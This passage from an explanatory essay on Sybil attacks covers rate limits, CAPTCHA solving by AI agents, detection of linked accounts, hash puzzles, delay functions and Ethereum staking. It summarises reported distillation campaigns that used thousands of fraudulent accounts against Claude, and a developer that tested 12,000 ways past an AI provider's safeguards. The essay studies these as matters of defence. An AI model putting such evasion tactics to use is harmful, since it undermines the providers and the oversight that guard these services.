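requests in T minutes. With B = 20 and r = 6, someone can send 20 requests at once and then one every ten seconds, or 380 in the first hour. Honest people can work in bursts, and the limit still holds down their average.

An attacker with n accounts has n buckets, so he can make n times as many requests. With 100 accounts he can make 38,000 requests in the first hour, including 2,000 in the first second. Full buckets for new accounts also encourage whitewashing, because he can use up 20 tokens, discard the account and open another without waiting for a refill. New accounts could start with empty buckets, but 100 accounts would still allow 36,000 requests in the first hour.

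A limit on the whole service caps total use however many accounts there are, but an attacker with many accounts can still take capacity from everyone else. Suppose a service can answer 10,000 requests a minute and, when it is busy, divides them equally among the accounts in use. With 900 honest accounts and 100 false ones, the attacker gets 10% of the capacity. With 2,100 false ones, the attacker gets 70%, and each honest account drops from 10 requests a minute to about 3.3.

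### What to attach the limit to

A service can apply a rate limit to something other than an account, such as an internet address. But because IPv4 addresses are scarce, universities and mobile networks often put hundreds of people behind one. If 500 students share an address, a limit of 380 requests an hour gives each of them less than one request an hour on average. An attacker, meanwhile, can rent more addresses for very little money.

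With IPv6, a single home connection normally comes with at least 2⁶⁴ addresses, so a limit on each address is ineffective. Services have to limit each block of addresses instead. But providers give customers different amounts of address space, so a service that counts each block as one customer would count some customers as 256.

Programs usually identify themselves with an API key, which is a kind of password. One customer can often create many keys, so the service has to add up the use of all that customer's keys. Someone who steals a key uses up the victim's allowance, and blocking the key cuts off both the thief and the victim.

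An account is closer to a person, but attackers can open accounts in bulk. Many people can also share one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that looked like a single user but was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Using one bucket for the account and another for the address helps somewhat. Suppose each request takes a token from its account's bucket, which gets six a minute, and one from its address's bucket, which gets 60. An attacker with 100 accounts on one address can then make 60 requests a minute instead of 600, and needs ten addresses to get back to 600. But 30 colleagues sharing an office address get two requests a minute each instead of six.

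### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs were meant to limit account creation by requiring some human attention for each account. A ten-second puzzle is a small nuisance to someone opening one account, but solving enough of them to open 10,000 accounts would take 28 hours. A decade ago, paid solvers charged $7 for that work.

AI systems can now solve many CAPTCHAs without human help. On Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark with 20 kinds of puzzle, people solved 93% and the best AI agent solved 40%. Later that year, the company Roundtable tested three AI agents on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures probably understate what an attacker can do today.

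Even a mediocre success rate is enough if the service allows retries. An agent that passes 60% of the time has a 94% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, and one that passes 40% of the time has a 78% chance. A service can't forbid retries, because people fail these puzzles too.

### The accounts that copied Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese competitors of using false accounts to collect training data. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic said the purpose was distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely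 distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic said these campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers needed accounts that appeared to belong to someone else. They used proxy services, which run large networks of false accounts and resell the access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

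Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. An account with the token bucket described above could make that many requests in under two hours. Anthropic did not say how long these campaigns lasted, but dates are available for some later ones. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, and Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the figures from that accusation. The other rows of the table come from Anthropic's September report. The account and exchange counts are approximate, and the last column is calculated by division.

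| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 | 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 | 13 |

The average account made roughly one request an hour or fewer, except at Alibaba's peak, when it still made only one every 100 seconds. A programmer working with an AI coding tool can easily make more than one an hour. Some accounts may have been much busier than average, but a daily limit low enough to stop these campaigns would have locked out many paying customers.

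The campaigns stood out only when Anthropic looked at many accounts together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Hundreds of accounts might send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, although each prompt would have looked harmless on its own. Moonshot's campaign was harder to spot because it used several types of account. Anthropic said it traced each campaign to a company through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity.

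By September, Anthropic was trying to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, rather than ban them one by one. It could also require the owner of a suspicious account to verify their identity. Treating an organisation's accounts as a group is a form of adding up an entity's holdings before applying the limit, and it works only for accounts known to be linked. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July.

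The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and they did not immediately answer Reuters, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, who said distillation was common across the industry and the accusations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic's September report later accused SenseTime too.

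After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had done this and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* summarises the statement, which was not about the February accounts. Three American security agencies later named six Chinese companies in an advisory. China rejected that too, but The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that China did not address the allegations against individual companies.

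All the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused and used the February post to argue for export controls on chips. Outsiders can't check the counts without Anthropic's logs. I trust the general pattern of many lightly used accounts more than any single total, because I would expect it from anyone trying to stay below a per-account limit.

### Searching for linked accounts after an airdrop

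On a public blockchain, outsiders can look for linked accounts themselves because every payment is visible. Analysts have often done this for airdrops, in which a project gives free tokens to its early users. Many airdrops give each address a minimum amount or cap the largest awards, so a user can receive more by splitting activity across several addresses. The project then tries to remove linked addresses before it distributes the tokens.

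Analysts look for addresses that received their first money from the same source, did the same things at about the same time, or later sent their tokens to the same place. These patterns don't prove that one person controls the addresses. An exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from a single address. People who follow the same online guide on the same evening will match in both timing and behavior, so even two signals together can mislead.

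LayerZero, which passes messages between blockchains, tried to get Sybils to identify themselves before its June 2024 airdrop. It offered people who reported their own false addresses 15% of the tokens they would otherwise have received. Anyone who kept quiet and was caught would get nothing. It then offered bounty hunters 10% of the tokens intended for any Sybil addresses they exposed. Its list of suspected Sybils grew to about 803,000 addresses, and about 1.28 million addresses qualified for the airdrop.

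The offer of 15% appeals mainly to people who expect to be caught. If an attacker thinks LayerZero will find an address with probability p, keeping quiet is worth 1 − p of the full award on average, so he does better to confess only if p is above 85%. LayerZero would have found most of those addresses anyway. The confessions save work and give analysts examples to learn from, although the examples come disproportionately from careless attackers. A confession doesn't prove guilt, because an honest user who was 90% sure of being wrongly excluded would also do better to confess.

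Bounties have a different weakness: if reports cost nothing to file, a hunter who is usually wrong can still make money, and someone has to read every report. A deposit that hunters lose when a report fails would discourage guessing, but also hunters who can't afford the deposit.

Some projects catch very few linked accounts before they pay. In November 2025 Bubblemaps, a company that maps links between blockchain addresses, said that one entity had claimed about 60% of an airdrop by the project aPriori through some 14,000 addresses. After the tokens had gone out, Bubblemaps inferred the common owner from the similar small sums that an exchange had sent to the addresses within a short period.

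The number of honest users such filters exclude is hard to establish because no list of the accounts' true owners exists. If the sample-based estimate for Gitcoin's GR14 round was right, at least 38% of the accounts Gitcoin flagged in that round were honest, and it wrongly flagged at least about 18% of all honest donors.

### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

A detector can look accurate and still flag mostly honest people if false accounts are rare. For example, if 2% of a service's 100,000 accounts are false, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones will flag 1,800 false accounts and 4,900 honest ones.

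| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False accounts | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest accounts | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 flagged accounts, 73% are honest. If each account were due $500 from an airdrop, the filter would keep $900,000 from Sybils and deny honest users $2.45 million. If 30% of accounts were false, the same detector would flag 27,000 false accounts and 3,500 honest ones, so only 11% of the flagged accounts would be honest. A filter that works tolerably well on an airdrop full of farmers may therefore do serious harm on an ordinary service, where false accounts are rarer.

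If a detector catches a fraction t of false accounts and wrongly flags a fraction f of honest ones, most of the accounts it flags are honest whenever the share of false accounts is below

f / (t + f).

Here that is about 5%. If only 2% of accounts are false, the service would have to cut f from 5% to 0.2% to bring honest accounts down to a tenth of those flagged. It might do this by flagging only large groups of accounts with several links between them, but it would then miss smaller groups.

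Appeals correct some of these mistakes. Suppose three quarters of the honest people on the list appeal successfully, and so do a tenth of the Sybils. The list shrinks to 2,845 accounts, and 43% of them still belong to honest people. Staff would have to approve 3,855 appeals and read more than that. Some honest people never appeal because they miss the notice or don't think the account is worth the trouble.

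Wrongly flagging an honest user does less harm if the service asks for one more piece of evidence instead of banning the account, since most honest users can then carry on after a delay. The check is useful only if it uses different evidence from the detector, because a reviewer who looks at the same timing and payments will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes.

### Why detection gets worse with use

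These error rates also hold only if attackers keep behaving as they did when the designer measured the rates. Suppose a project announces that it will exclude any group of 20 or more addresses funded from the same source. An attacker with 1,000 addresses can fund them from 53 sources and keep every group below 20. The rule will still catch honest people who happen to share a source. If such changes cut the catch rate of the detector in the table from 90% to 30%, it will flag 600 false accounts and the same 4,900 honest ones, so 89% of the accounts it flags will be honest.

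An airdrop has the advantage that the project can record everyone's activity up to a certain date and choose its criteria afterwards, when nobody can change their history. LayerZero, for example, recorded activity before it announced its rules on Sybils. But attackers preparing for the next airdrop can study which addresses got through.

A service that stays open has no fixed record to analyse, and attackers can experiment on it. Anthropic describes a developer that sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way past one of Anthropic's safeguards, and then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. Attackers can test account detection similarly, by opening accounts that differ in a few respects and seeing which ones stay open.

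Keeping the criteria secret slows this down, but honest users then have to guess what to disprove in an appeal. Another option is to wait and ban many accounts at once, so that the attacker can't tell which action exposed them, but the accounts remain useful to him in the meantime. In the earlier example of resold AI credit, each extra month was worth $1.40 per account, so a month's delay on 10,000 accounts would give him $14,000.

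## Making each identity pay in computation

A service that can't tell which accounts belong to the same person can still require some computation from each one. The usual choice is a hash puzzle, which requires no phone number or payment and reveals nothing about the person who solves it. The main difficulty is that an attacker may have thousands of times as much computing power as an honest user.

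### How a hash puzzle works

The puzzle is the one Douceur suggested for testing processing power. The service sends a text it has never used before, and the solver appends a number to it, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the hash of the result begins with d zero bits. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2ᵈ, so the solver needs about 2ᵈ tries on average, or 65,536 when d is 16. The service needs only one hash to check the answer. By chance, about one solver in twenty needs more than three times the average number of tries.

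Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring a similar computation for each email, although with different mathematical problems. Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco (2017) list their requirements: the problem must be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many together must not reduce the work for each one. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer would have to do the computation a million times.

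Adam Back independently invented a similar scheme, Hashcash, in 1997. Its puzzle text includes the recipient's address and the time, so a sender can't use one solution for several recipients, and a recipient can reject old solutions.

Bitcoin's mining puzzle is also a hash puzzle. Bitcoin avoids the Sybil problem by never counting identities. A thousand nodes that share one machine try no more hashes than one node on it.

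A system that counts identities can require computational work once, at registration, or repeatedly. If it requires the work only once, an attacker can accumulate identities, as with a phone check. Requiring it repeatedly limits how many identities the attacker can keep, but every honest member has to repeat the work too.

### Why puzzles did not stop spam

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard an email puzzle would have to be to limit spam. They first considered a spammer who buys his own computers. A $500 machine that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection bring this to about a dollar. If he wants a dollar of daily profit per machine and can charge advertisers 0.1 cents per message, he needs to send 2,000 messages a day from each one. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the puzzle has to take at least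 43 seconds to limit him to that number.

Spammers would buy fast machines, and even the puzzles whose speed varied least between computers ran four times faster on some than on others. Puzzles hard enough to limit each of a spammer's machines to 2,000 messages a day would therefore limit an honest user with a slow machine to only about 500. That is about eight times the 60 or so messages a day that the average honest machine sent, excluding mailing lists.

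Hijacked machines make the problem worse because the spammer doesn't pay for them. People received about 25 billion legitimate emails a day in 2004. To keep spam down to 1% of that, a puzzle would have to limit spammers to 250 million messages a day. If they controlled a million hijacked machines, that would be 250 messages a day from each, so the puzzle for each message would have to take 346 seconds. An honest user with an average machine would then need almost six hours of computing to send her 60 messages.

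Many people send more email than average. Laurie and Clayton examined a day of email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. If puzzles had limited each customer to 250 messages a day, about 1.6% of them could not have sent all their mail. Applied as 11 messages an hour, the same limit would have delayed mail for 13% of customers, because many honest users switch on their computers just before they write and so can't solve puzzles all night as spammers' machines can.

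A puzzle for opening an account can take longer to solve than one for sending an email, because people open accounts much less often than they send messages. But even with a ten-minute puzzle, a million hijacked machines could open 144 million accounts a day. Limiting them to 10,000 a day would require a puzzle that takes one machine 100 days to solve.

The best replies to Laurie and Clayton stopped requiring the same amount of computation for every message. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed requiring it only for messages that a spam filter flags as suspicious. Camp and Liu proposed setting the amount by the sender's reputation. According to CircleID, they noted that a machine that has just started sending email has a more than 95% chance of sending spam. These schemes spare most honest senders, but they depend on the filter or the reputation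 score to identify who should do the work. Laurie and Clayton had expected such hybrids and thought they would be complex and fragile.

### A phone and a graphics card

Attackers can also buy hardware that computes hashes much faster than an ordinary device. The table uses hash rates that Maleki and colleagues collected in *Beyond Identity Creation*, except for the phone's, which is an assumption. The puzzle requires 24 zero bits, or about 17 million tries.

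| Device | Hashes per second | Average time per puzzle | Puzzles solved while the phone solves one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phone (assumed) | 2 million | 8.4 seconds | 1 |
| Laptop core | 6.1 million | 2.8 seconds | 3 |
| RTX 4090 graphics card | 21 billion | 0.0008 seconds | 10,500 |
| Antminer S21 mining machine | 200 trillion | under a millionth of a second | 100 million |

The ratios are rough because these rates come from different tests and a Bitcoin miner may not be able to solve another service's puzzles. Making the puzzle harder does not change the ratios. If a puzzle requires 30 zero bits, the phone needs nine minutes and the graphics card needs a twentieth of a second.

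A repeated puzzle also needs the shared deadline that Douceur called for. If each identity had to solve one puzzle an hour, at any time in that hour, a single graphics card in a data centre could keep about 4.5 million identities active. If all the identities had to answer within the same ten seconds, the card could keep only about 12,500 active, but about three in ten honest phones would miss the deadline by chance.

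### A price that rises during an attack

A puzzle hard enough to limit an attack is unnecessarily hard the rest of the time. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, describe a scheme called Ergo that requires more work only when many identities are joining. Ergo estimates how often honest identities join. If the estimate is one a minute, a newcomer has to do one unit of work plus one more for every identity that joined in the last minute.

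Once the number of arrivals and departures reaches an eleventh of the membership, Ergo holds a purge. Every member must solve a puzzle that takes one unit of computation at the same time, and Ergo removes those who fail. This stops the attacker from slowly building up more identities than his computing power can support.

Suppose a network has 110,000 honest members, one honest newcomer arrives each minute, and nobody leaves. An attacker adds 99 identities a minute. Each new identity then has to do about 100 units of work to join, so the attacker does about 9,900 units a minute and the honest newcomer does 100. A purge every 100 minutes requires another 110,000 units of work from the honest members, or 1,100 a minute. Honest participants therefore do about 1,200 units a minute, roughly an eighth of what the attacker does. If joining had still required only one unit, the attacker would have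 done only 99 units a minute, and the purges would still have required 1,100 a minute from honest members.

Honest participants have the advantage only in large attacks. If the attacker adds nine identities a minute, he does about 90 units of computation and the honest participants do about 120. Raising the rate to 99 multiplies his computation by 110 but theirs by only ten.

Gupta and colleagues prove that false identities always make up less than a sixth of the membership, except with a very small probability. They also prove that honest participants together spend at most a constant times

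√(T(J + 1)) + J

per second, where T is what the attacker spends per second and J is the number of honest arrivals per second. An attacker who spends 100 times as much can therefore raise the first part of the bound only tenfold. In *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019), they had already shown that no scheme in a large family can do better than this, apart from the constant.

Honest newcomers cannot be identified directly, so Ergo estimates the rate at which they join from the time it takes for a large part of the membership to change. Since purges keep false identities below a sixth of the membership, honest members must account for much of that change. In simulations the estimate was between 0.08 and 4 times the true rate, although the proof allows for much larger errors. The proof assumes that the rate of honest arrivals does not change too abruptly, that honest members' clocks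 agree closely, and that a server or a trustworthy committee runs the scheme.

The most demanding assumption is that the attacker can solve at most an eighteenth of the puzzles when everyone is solving at once. One RTX 4090 solves hash puzzles about as fast as 3,500 laptop cores, so a network would need almost 60,000 honest cores to keep an attacker with one such card below that limit. Ergo can use other resources, such as bandwidth or human effort, but the attacker's share of those has to be just as small.

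The simulations used patterns of arrivals and departures from Bitcoin and three other networks. In the largest attacks, honest participants did about a hundredth of the computation they would have done under earlier schemes that require them to solve puzzles at fixed intervals. In those schemes, the amount of computation has to be set in advance for the largest attack expected.

Honest participants do less computation in total, but an honest person who joins during an attack must do as much as each false identity. If a unit of computation takes one second on her phone, she waits 100 seconds in the example. In *Bankrupting DoS Attackers*, Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues (2022) apply a similar scheme to individual requests, so that a server can require more computation per request while someone is flooding it.

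### Puzzles against web crawlers

Small websites have recently revived hash puzzles to keep out crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that over 20 days, crawlers made up 80–95% of the traffic to the website of a water-testing group in Ithaca, New York, and slowed the site for real visitors. Duke University Libraries found that bots used a wide range of addresses and took up any capacity it added. In June 2025 it began using Anubis, a free program that makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before the page is shown.

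By default, Anubis requires a visitor's computer to find a hash that starts with 16 zero bits, then admits the visitor for a week. In *Anubis*, Ormandy calculated how long this would take a crawler. Google's free cloud machine can try about two million hashes a second, enough to solve 32 puzzles. About 11,500 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub, so he assumed that the same number of sites used it. The free machine could get a week's access to all of them in six minutes.

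A crawler that discarded its passes and solved a new puzzle for every page would not spend much either. The same machine could solve the puzzles for a million pages in under nine hours. At 1.6 cents an hour, the lowest cloud price that Maleki and colleagues found for a processor core, that would cost 14 cents.

Yet Anubis has blocked many crawlers. On a forum page about *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, the operators of two Finnish publishing platforms reported that it cut their traffic by 60–70%. The computation the puzzle requires can't explain this drop. The developer's explanation, in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, is that the most common crawlers cannot run JavaScript, the language the puzzle is sent in. Any small task in JavaScript would have stopped them.

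This protection lasts only until crawlers add the missing software. Anubis kept most crawlers off Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source code, for several months. In August 2025, Codeberg said that many could now solve the puzzles, according to Scrappey, which sells web-scraping tools. Anubis's developer later wrote in *Sometimes CPU cores are odd* (2025) that adding the puzzle may have been a mistake.

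The Finnish platforms received no reports of blocked visitors, though someone who can't open a page may leave without reporting it. Ormandy found many complaints from people with slow devices, and Anubis blocked him from the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive because he wasn't using a desktop browser. As Zakaria (2026) points out, a crawler can reuse its pass for so many requests that the computation per request is close to zero, while a person has to wait for several seconds. A harder puzzle would lengthen that wait long before the computing bill mattered to an AI company.

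### Work that extra processors cannot speed up

A hash puzzle favors large computers because thousands of processors can try different numbers at once. Maleki and colleagues propose using a verifiable delay function instead. This is a long calculation in which each step needs the previous step's result, so extra processors don't speed it up. Anyone can check the result in a fraction of a second.

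In their scheme, every identity must complete its own calculation in each period by a shared deadline. The calculation starts from the identity's key combined with a random number that nobody knows before the period begins, so an attacker can't start early or use one result for two identities. The fastest known processor is only two to eight times faster than the ordinary computers they considered, and they estimate that a specialised chip might be 28 times faster. They did not test phones, but if a phone were three times slower than their slowest machine, the processor's advantage would be about 24 times, compared with 10,500 times for the graphics card in the hash puzzle.

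The next table shows the attacker's share of active identities in a network with 10,000 honest participants. An honest participant's laptop core takes the whole period to solve the hash puzzle. In the delay-function rows, the attacker's cores are seven times as fast as an honest participant's device.

| Repeated work | Attacker's hardware | Share of identities |
|---|---|---:|
| Hash puzzle | 1 graphics card | 26% |
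| Hash puzzle | 10 graphics cards | 78% |
| Delay function | 1 core | 0.07% |
| Delay function | 100 cores | 6.5% |
| Delay function | 1,000 cores | 41% |

Work of this kind limits how many identities each processor can keep active, however many the attacker has registered, but not how many processors he can use. With a ten-second calculation every hour, keeping a million identities active would take about 143,000 cores at the same moment, which few attackers could assemble. But 10,000 identities would take only about 1,430 cores. Maleki and colleagues estimate that renting cores just for the deadlines costs about six times the theoretical minimum, or less than three cents per identity per month. At that rate, the attacker could keep his 10,000 identities, half of the network, active for about $275 a month.

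A company that already owns the cores would pay even less. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scarcity Is Not Enough* that computing hardware can be bought once, divided among any number of identities, and used for years. Electricity must be paid for in every period, but a wealthy party can pay for thousands of identities as easily as an honest member pays for one.

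## Weighting by money at stake

Proof of stake weights identities by money instead of computing power. A participant locks up tokens under an identity, which gains influence in proportion to the amount. Ethereum, the largest blockchain that works this way, calls these identities validators and requires each to lock at least 32 ether, its currency. Every twelve seconds it picks one validator at random, with odds proportional to stake, to propose the next block of transactions. The others take turns voting on the blocks, and a block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it.

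Ethereum can punish a validator that cheats by destroying part of its stake and expelling it, a penalty known as slashing. Ethereum.org's *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* lists the offences as proposing two different blocks for the same turn and casting contradictory votes. Both leave signed messages that anyone can check, so nobody has to judge what the validator intended.

Splitting a stake among validators doesn't change its total weight, because weight is proportional to the amount staked. In April 2026 validators had locked 38.8 million ether. At that total, an owner with 2,048 ether in one validator would propose about 139 blocks a year on average. If she divided the ether equally among 64 validators, each would propose about 2.2 blocks, and her total would stay the same. An attacker who wanted a third of the weight would have to lock another 19.4 million ether, half as much as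 everyone else combined, however many validators he used.

In exchange, Ethereum gives up equality between people. An owner with 320,000 ether proposes 10,000 times as many blocks as one with 32. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* describes this as a fairness principle because rewards are proportional to stake. But running a validator takes at least 32 ether, so someone with ten can't run one. Like any minimum, this encourages small owners to combine their holdings, and many put their ether into pools.

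### Ethereum's cap on each validator

Until May 2025, Ethereum counted at most 32 ether per validator. *EIP-7251*, the Ethereum Improvement Proposal that specified the change, traces the cap to an earlier design that divided validators into small groups and needed an honest majority in each. Keeping weights nearly equal made it harder for one large validator to dominate a group. But the cap did not limit how many validators one owner could have, and each extra one needed only another 32 ether, which the owner wanted to stake anyway. Lido, a pool that spreads its customers' ether among many companies, had about 300,000 validators and 30% of the stake in 2023, according to figures cited by Maleki and colleagues.

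The cap also created a lot of extra work. By October 2023 Ethereum had over 830,000 validators, and each sent its own signed votes for the rest of the network to process, even if thousands of them had the same owner. *Increase the MAX_EFFECTIVE_BALANCE* (Neuder, D’Amato and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a higher cap to reduce the number of validators, partly so that Ethereum could later make blocks final sooner. The Pectra upgrade of May 2025 raised the cap to 2,048 ether, kept the minimum at 32, and made merging validators optional.

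Most owners have not merged their validators. Benseddik, Kraner and Tessone (2026), in *When Staking Rewards Compound*, counted 922,721 active validators on 7 April 2026. Only 11,575 had the higher cap, but they held a quarter of the stake. Most of the ether in these validators came from new deposits. Owners had merged about 53,600 old validators into 2,150 larger ones, which accounted for only 4% of the stake. Roughly half of all requests to merge or convert validators had come in the last month, so the pace may be increasing.

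Large operators have little financial reason to adopt the higher cap quickly. The cap lets a validator's rewards stay in its stake and earn further rewards. In simulations, this added 4.7% to the voting and proposal rewards of owners with up to 2,048 ether, but only 0.3% to those of owners with around 10,000.

The number of validators is a poor guide to the number of participants. The validator count fell by about 5% between January and April 2026, while the total stake rose by 9%. The table shows the largest operators' shares in January, as reported in The Block's *Ethereum staking sees institutional return as validator exit queue collapses*, and roughly how many validators each would need under either cap.

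| Operator | Share of stake | Validators at 32 ether | Validators at 2,048 ether |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lido | 22.1% | 246,000 | 3,850 |
| Binance | 9.2% | 102,000 | 1,590 |
| Ether.fi | 6.1% | 68,000 | 1,060 |
| Coinbase | 5.1% | 57,000 | 890 |
| Figment | 4.1% | 46,000 | 720 |

The first three had 37% between them, enough to stop blocks from becoming final if they acted together. That may overstate the danger, because separate companies run Lido's validators. But a list of operators can also miss a large owner who uses several of them. *Bitmine’s ETH Treasury Hits 4.9% of Supply Amid Staking Risks* (Jones, 2026) reported in November that the company Bitmine owned 4.9% of all ether and had staked most of it. Validators held 35.9% of all ether at the end of September, according to *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (EconoTimes, 2026), so Bitmine probably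 had between 7% and 14% of the stake.

All these shares depend on labels that outsiders attach to validators, because the blockchain does not record who runs them. Benseddik and colleagues had no label for about a fifth of the validators they studied and counted them as people staking on their own, though some may belong to unidentified companies.

Bitcoin's computing power is concentrated too. Maleki and colleagues cite measurements from 2018 in which the four largest mining pools accounted for 55.5% of it. However, a pool doesn't own its members' machines, and members can leave if the pool misbehaves.

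### Penalties for failing together

An operator with thousands of validators often runs them with the same software on a few machines, so one fault can stop them all. If the penalty for a failure grows with the amount of stake that fails at the same time, a large operator loses more per ether staked than a small one, and the system can apply the penalty without identifying who owns each validator.

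Slashing already works this way. According to eth2book.info's *Slashing*, a slashed validator with a stake of B loses a further

3 × B × S/T,

up to the whole of B. T is the total stake, and S is the stake slashed in the 18 days before and after. A validator with 32 ether that Ethereum slashes alone loses less than 0.1 ether in all. If 5% of the stake commits an offence in the same period, each validator involved loses 15%, as Figment's *Beyond the Basics* calculates, and if a third does, they lose everything. S counts ether, so an owner can't reduce the penalty by using more validators. Nearly every slashing so far has followed an accident in which an operator ran the same validator on two machines, so the penalty has little record against real attacks.

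Simply going offline is different. Ethereum charges a validator the same whether it fails alone or with 30% of the stake, and the charge rises only if so many are offline that blocks stop becoming final. dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, propose multiplying one of the penalties by

1 + 765 × e,

up to a maximum of 256, where e is the share of stake offline in excess of the recent average. If an extra 1% is offline, the factor is about 9, and at 10% it is about 78. An operator with a tenth of the stake whose validators all failed for a day would lose around 9,000 ether, some 21 times as much as today. Someone whose single validator failed alone would still lose about a day's rewards. The proposal is a draft and not yet in force.

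In *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, Vitalik Buterin tested the assumption that validators run by the same operator tend to fail together. He counted how often two validators with the same known operator missed a vote at the same time, then repeated the count after replacing each with a random validator that had a similar failure rate. Validators with the same operator had brief lapses together 78% more often than the random ones, but longer outages together only 7% more often.

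Validators with the same owner do not always fail together, though. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), which supports the network's development, runs its own validators on a mix of rented and self-managed hardware in several countries, using less common software. It did this for reliability, but an owner who wanted to avoid the penalty could do the same. Buterin answers that separate set-ups cost money and so reduce the advantage of being large. A home staker replied that hardware is a small part of that advantage. Once a company has paid for monitoring, automation and staff on call, it can copy the arrangement to another site cheaply.

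The penalty also does nothing about an owner who misuses validators while keeping them online. Another commenter on Buterin's post pointed out that an exchange could spread 90% of the stake over many set-ups and the network would still be in terrible shape. If the exchange kept someone's transactions out of blocks, none of its validators would fail, so it would pay no penalty.

Conversely, validators with different owners can fail at the same time. In December 2025 a fault in Prysm, a program that many validators run, contributed to an outage that took up to 29.8% of the stake offline. Under the draft rule, a typical affected validator would have lost almost five days' rewards, even if its owner had no other validators. Supporters of the rule argued in the same discussion that people choose their software and can pick something less popular. That is a reasonable way to encourage variety,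 but it means the rule partly penalizes people for using popular software.

### Refundable deposits

Other services can use the same idea by requiring a deposit for each account and returning it when the account closes. The deposit costs an attacker much less than its face value. If he can borrow at 5% a year, a $100 deposit costs him $5 a year, or 42 cents a month. Ten thousand accounts would tie up $1 million but cost only about $4,200 a month. If he needs each account for just a week, he can use the same $100 for 52 accounts in turn, at ten cents each. The service therefore has to hold each deposit long enough to detect any abuse by the account.

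Honest users may pay more than the attacker does. Someone who has to put the $100 on a credit card at 25% interest pays $25 a year, and someone without savings or credit can't join.

A deposit costs an attacker less if it earns a return. Ethereum's validators were earning about 2.63% a year in September 2026. An attacker who borrowed ether at 5% would pay a net 2.37%, or about 0.76 ether a year for each 32-ether validator. Someone who would have held the ether anyway makes money by locking it up.

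The threat of losing the deposit deters attackers far more than the lost interest does. The reseller of AI credit described earlier made $2.50 on each account over two months. The deposit would have to be $300 for lost interest alone to remove that profit. If the service kept the deposit whenever it banned an account, and every account ended in a ban, a deposit of $2.50 would be enough. If the reseller closed half his accounts before they were banned and recovered those deposits, the deposit would need to be about $5.

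But the service needs good grounds for keeping someone's deposit. Ethereum slashes validators only for offences it can prove from their signed messages, and owning 10,000 validators is not an offence. A service that suspects two accounts have the same owner rarely has such proof.

### Votes by token holders

Many DAOs give each token one vote, so splitting tokens among wallets gains nothing, but a few large holders can decide the outcome. A cap on votes per wallet fails in the same way as early corporations' caps on votes per shareholder. It is also easier to evade, because a token holder can open more wallets in a few minutes without having to find nominees, as large shareholders did.

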